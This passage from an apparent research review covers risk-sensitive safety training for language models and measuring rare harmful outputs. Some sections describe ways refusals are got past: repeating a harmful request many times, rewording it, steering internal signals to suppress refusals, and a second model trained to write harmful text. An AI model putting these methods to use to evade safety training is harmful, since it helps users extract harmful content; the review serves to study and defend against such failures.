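More realistic tests used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples. RePULSe divides its samples between two models, so its main model received half as many updates. RePULSe still offered a better trade-off between average reward and the share of bad responses, most clearly where that share was already low. It also appeared to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated strings of text, although that test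 covered only ten prompts.

These results depend on enough training. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, learning took longer, and RePULSe fell far behind standard methods that made twice as many passes through the data. A well-behaved starting model might also give the second model too few failures to learn from. The second model is also a hazard because its purpose is to write harmful text, and a capable version could do serious damage if someone stole it.

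In the realistic tests, a response counted as bad if the reward model used in training scored it below a threshold, so the tests couldn't detect harmful responses that this reward model scored highly.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then maximises helpfulness while limiting the average harm score, called the cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a method that replaces this limit with one based on stochastic dominance.

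One distribution of costs is stochastically smaller than another if its cost is no higher at any quantile level. Take five equally likely responses from each of three models:

| Model | Costs | Mean | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Even | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Lopsided | 0, 0, 1, 2, 12 | 3 | 12 |

Even's costs are stochastically smaller than the reference model's because no position in its list has a higher cost than the same position in the reference model's list. Lopsided has the lowest mean cost but fails the test because its worst response is worse than the reference model's.

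A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles, so if no quantile rises, the average can't rise either, whatever the weights. Dominance therefore keeps the mean, CVaR at every α and every other measure in this family from rising, so a developer who achieves it doesn't have to choose between them.

RAD's actual constraint is weaker than dominance. It requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)^{+}\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

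where *Q*(*q*) is the cost at quantile level *q*, *w* is a set of weights and κ is the required improvement. The sum counts quantiles where the cost fell and ignores those where it rose. With equal weights, Even scores 0.8 and Lopsided scores 2.2, so a requirement of 1 would accept Lopsided and reject Even. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't certify dominance by itself, but write that the ignored increases typically shrink towards zero as training finishes. Putting all the weight on the worst fifth would give Even a score of 1 and Lopsided a score of 0, but then the constraint only concerns CVaR.

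They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, with several sets of weights, three times each. The cost model used in training judged whether responses were safe. For a separate check, GPT-4o-mini compared RAD's responses with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that played no part in training, and picked the less harmful one:

| Weights on the quantiles | Safe responses | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
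|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One high quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst tail only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The model gave safe responses 55% of the time before either kind of training and 93% of the time after Safe RLHF. Weighting all costs equally did no better than Safe RLHF's limit on the average cost, so the improvement over Safe RLHF seems to come from emphasising high costs. On HarmBench, the power version has the most convincing lead. CVaR's lead of about 4 points is smaller than the variation between its training runs.

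The versions that used CVaR, linear weights or a single quantile scored lower than Safe RLHF on the reward model's measure of helpfulness, and the others scored about the same. The CVaR version had a better tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, so a developer who chose it would still be making the trade-off that full dominance avoids.

### One model for many levels of caution

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a language model that takes α as an input, as some robot policies do. The objective is

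$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\big]$$

where *x* is the prompt, *Y* is a response written at setting α, and *G* is its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is the version that calculates CVaR separately for each prompt.

This method uses the threshold formula for CVaR instead of discarding high-scoring responses. A small network predicts a threshold η for each prompt and α, and a response with score *G* is given the value η − (η − *G*)<sup>+</sup>/α. If α = 0.2 and η = 5, a response that scores 3 has a value of −5, while responses that score 6 and 9 both have a value of 5, so training concentrates on responses that score below the threshold.

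Writing α into the prompt gave poor control. In the preferred design, the model has five sets of adjustments to its attention layers, which relate the tokens in a text to each other, and a small network mixes the five sets according to α. The design increases the parameter count by 1% and training time by 8%. Using one set instead of five lowered CVaR at 0.2 on a safety task from 8.54 to 7.34, while using 16 or 32 made almost no difference.

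The main experiments used Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at the levels in between. On the safety task, which covers 19 kinds of harm, the CVaR at each level was as follows, with higher scores meaning less harm:

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
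| A separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One model trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One model trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| A blend of two fixed-level models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| Untrained model with α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |

The single adjustable model nearly matched the separate ones, but so did the model trained only at α = 0.1, at every level in the table, so being able to adjust α adds very little on this task. The score measures harm and not helpfulness, and the main reason to want a less cautious setting is to avoid losing helpfulness. Adjusting α seemed more useful on film reviews, where the adjustable model scored 0.90 at α = 0.8 and the one trained at 0.1 scored 0.79, though with standard deviations of 0.2 or more.

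To check the scoring model, the researchers asked Gemma 4, a larger language model, to compare the safety of responses. The separate models won 56% of comparisons with the adjustable model at α = 0.2 and about 53% at the other levels. Sharing one model therefore makes responses slightly less safe, a difference that barely shows in the original scores. Liu and colleagues also report that the adjustable model performed comparably to separate models in further experiments with up to 8 billion parameters.

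Their theory also covers levels between those used in training. If the model is within ε of the best possible CVaR at the trained levels, it is within ε + 2*Lh* at every level between them, where *h* is the spacing between trained levels and *L* is a constant that depends on the problem. Finer spacing therefore tightens the bound, but nothing guarantees that ε is small, because the convergence proof shows only that training reaches a point where small changes no longer improve the objective.

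The method does not specify who should set α, or how. Liu and colleagues know of no accepted procedure for choosing it in any field that uses CVaR. Studies of energy systems often try values from 0.1 down to 0.01, and researchers have estimated people's α from their choices, but a chatbot developer cannot determine the right level from either approach. A user could also raise α to make the model less careful. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers of high-stakes systems restrict α to a tested range, log the settings, and keep separate safety filters and human oversight. They also want human raters to score several responses to each prompt, so that researchers can average the worst scores without relying on a reward model.

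### Training for the best of several attempts

Reasoning training can instead aim to improve a model's best outputs. If a program can check the answer to a maths problem, a developer may care only whether one of several attempts succeeds, much as AlphaTensor's designers mainly wanted the best sequence of moves it could find.

When each attempt is simply right or wrong, and right with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

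$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For a single problem, raising *p* improves both one attempt and many, so a risk-seeking objective doesn't change which policy is best. The aims conflict when one network has to divide its ability among different problems. Suppose Specialist always solves one of two problems and never solves the other, while Generalist solves each of them 40% of the time:

| Model | Average success, one attempt | Average success, eight attempts |
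|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 50% | 50% |
| Generalist | 40% | 98% |

A developer could train a model for eight attempts by giving the whole group of answers a reward of 1 if any of them is right. A right answer then affects the reward only when the other seven are wrong. That happens 70% of the time if each answer has a 5% chance of being right, but less than 1% of the time if the chance is 50%. Learning therefore shifts towards hard problems, and the model has little reason to become more reliable on problems it already solves half the time, which is a disadvantage for users who ask only once.

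The two measures can also diverge without a risk-seeking objective. In *Start Classifying*, the model trained with a two-bin critic solved more problems at least once than the model trained with squared error, but succeeded slightly less often on average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who did use a risk-seeking objective, wanted one excellent solution to one problem, so worse typical attempts would not have mattered to them.

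### How often do rare harms occur?

The same formula applies when a user keeps repeating a harmful request. If a model complies once in 1,000 times, a user who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Most safety tests sample only one or a few responses per request, so they can easily miss such rare failures.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models that had already had safety training. They compared a single response, built from the most probable token at each step, with 10,000 random samples:

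| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge classified responses as harmful or safe, and with this many samples even a very accurate judge can inflate the results. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would report at least one harmful response for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge wrongly flags safe responses less often than that, at least for Olmo.

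Ten thousand samples per request is too many for routine testing. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they sample from an unsafe version of the model, much as RePULSe trains a second model to find failures. They make this version by shifting the model's internal signals in a direction that makes refusals less likely. To correct for the shift, they weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 100 of 500 samples are harmful and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated probability of harm is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

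A request with a low estimated probability of a harmful response can have a much higher one when reworded. The researchers had another language model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

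Predictions based on 30% of the reworded requests accurately estimated the highest risk among the rest. But the random split put different wordings of the same requests in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting the response to a new kind of request. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering.

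Harms this rare barely affect CVaR at the levels used in training. The lowest α in the main language model experiments was 0.1, which means averaging over the worst tenth of responses. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 makes up a thousandth of that tenth. If it scores −100 and the rest of the tenth averages 5, it lowers the CVaR by about 0.1. In batches of 100 responses, it would appear about once every 100 batches. RePULSe addresses this problem directly, but the largest model in its tests had 1 billion parameters.
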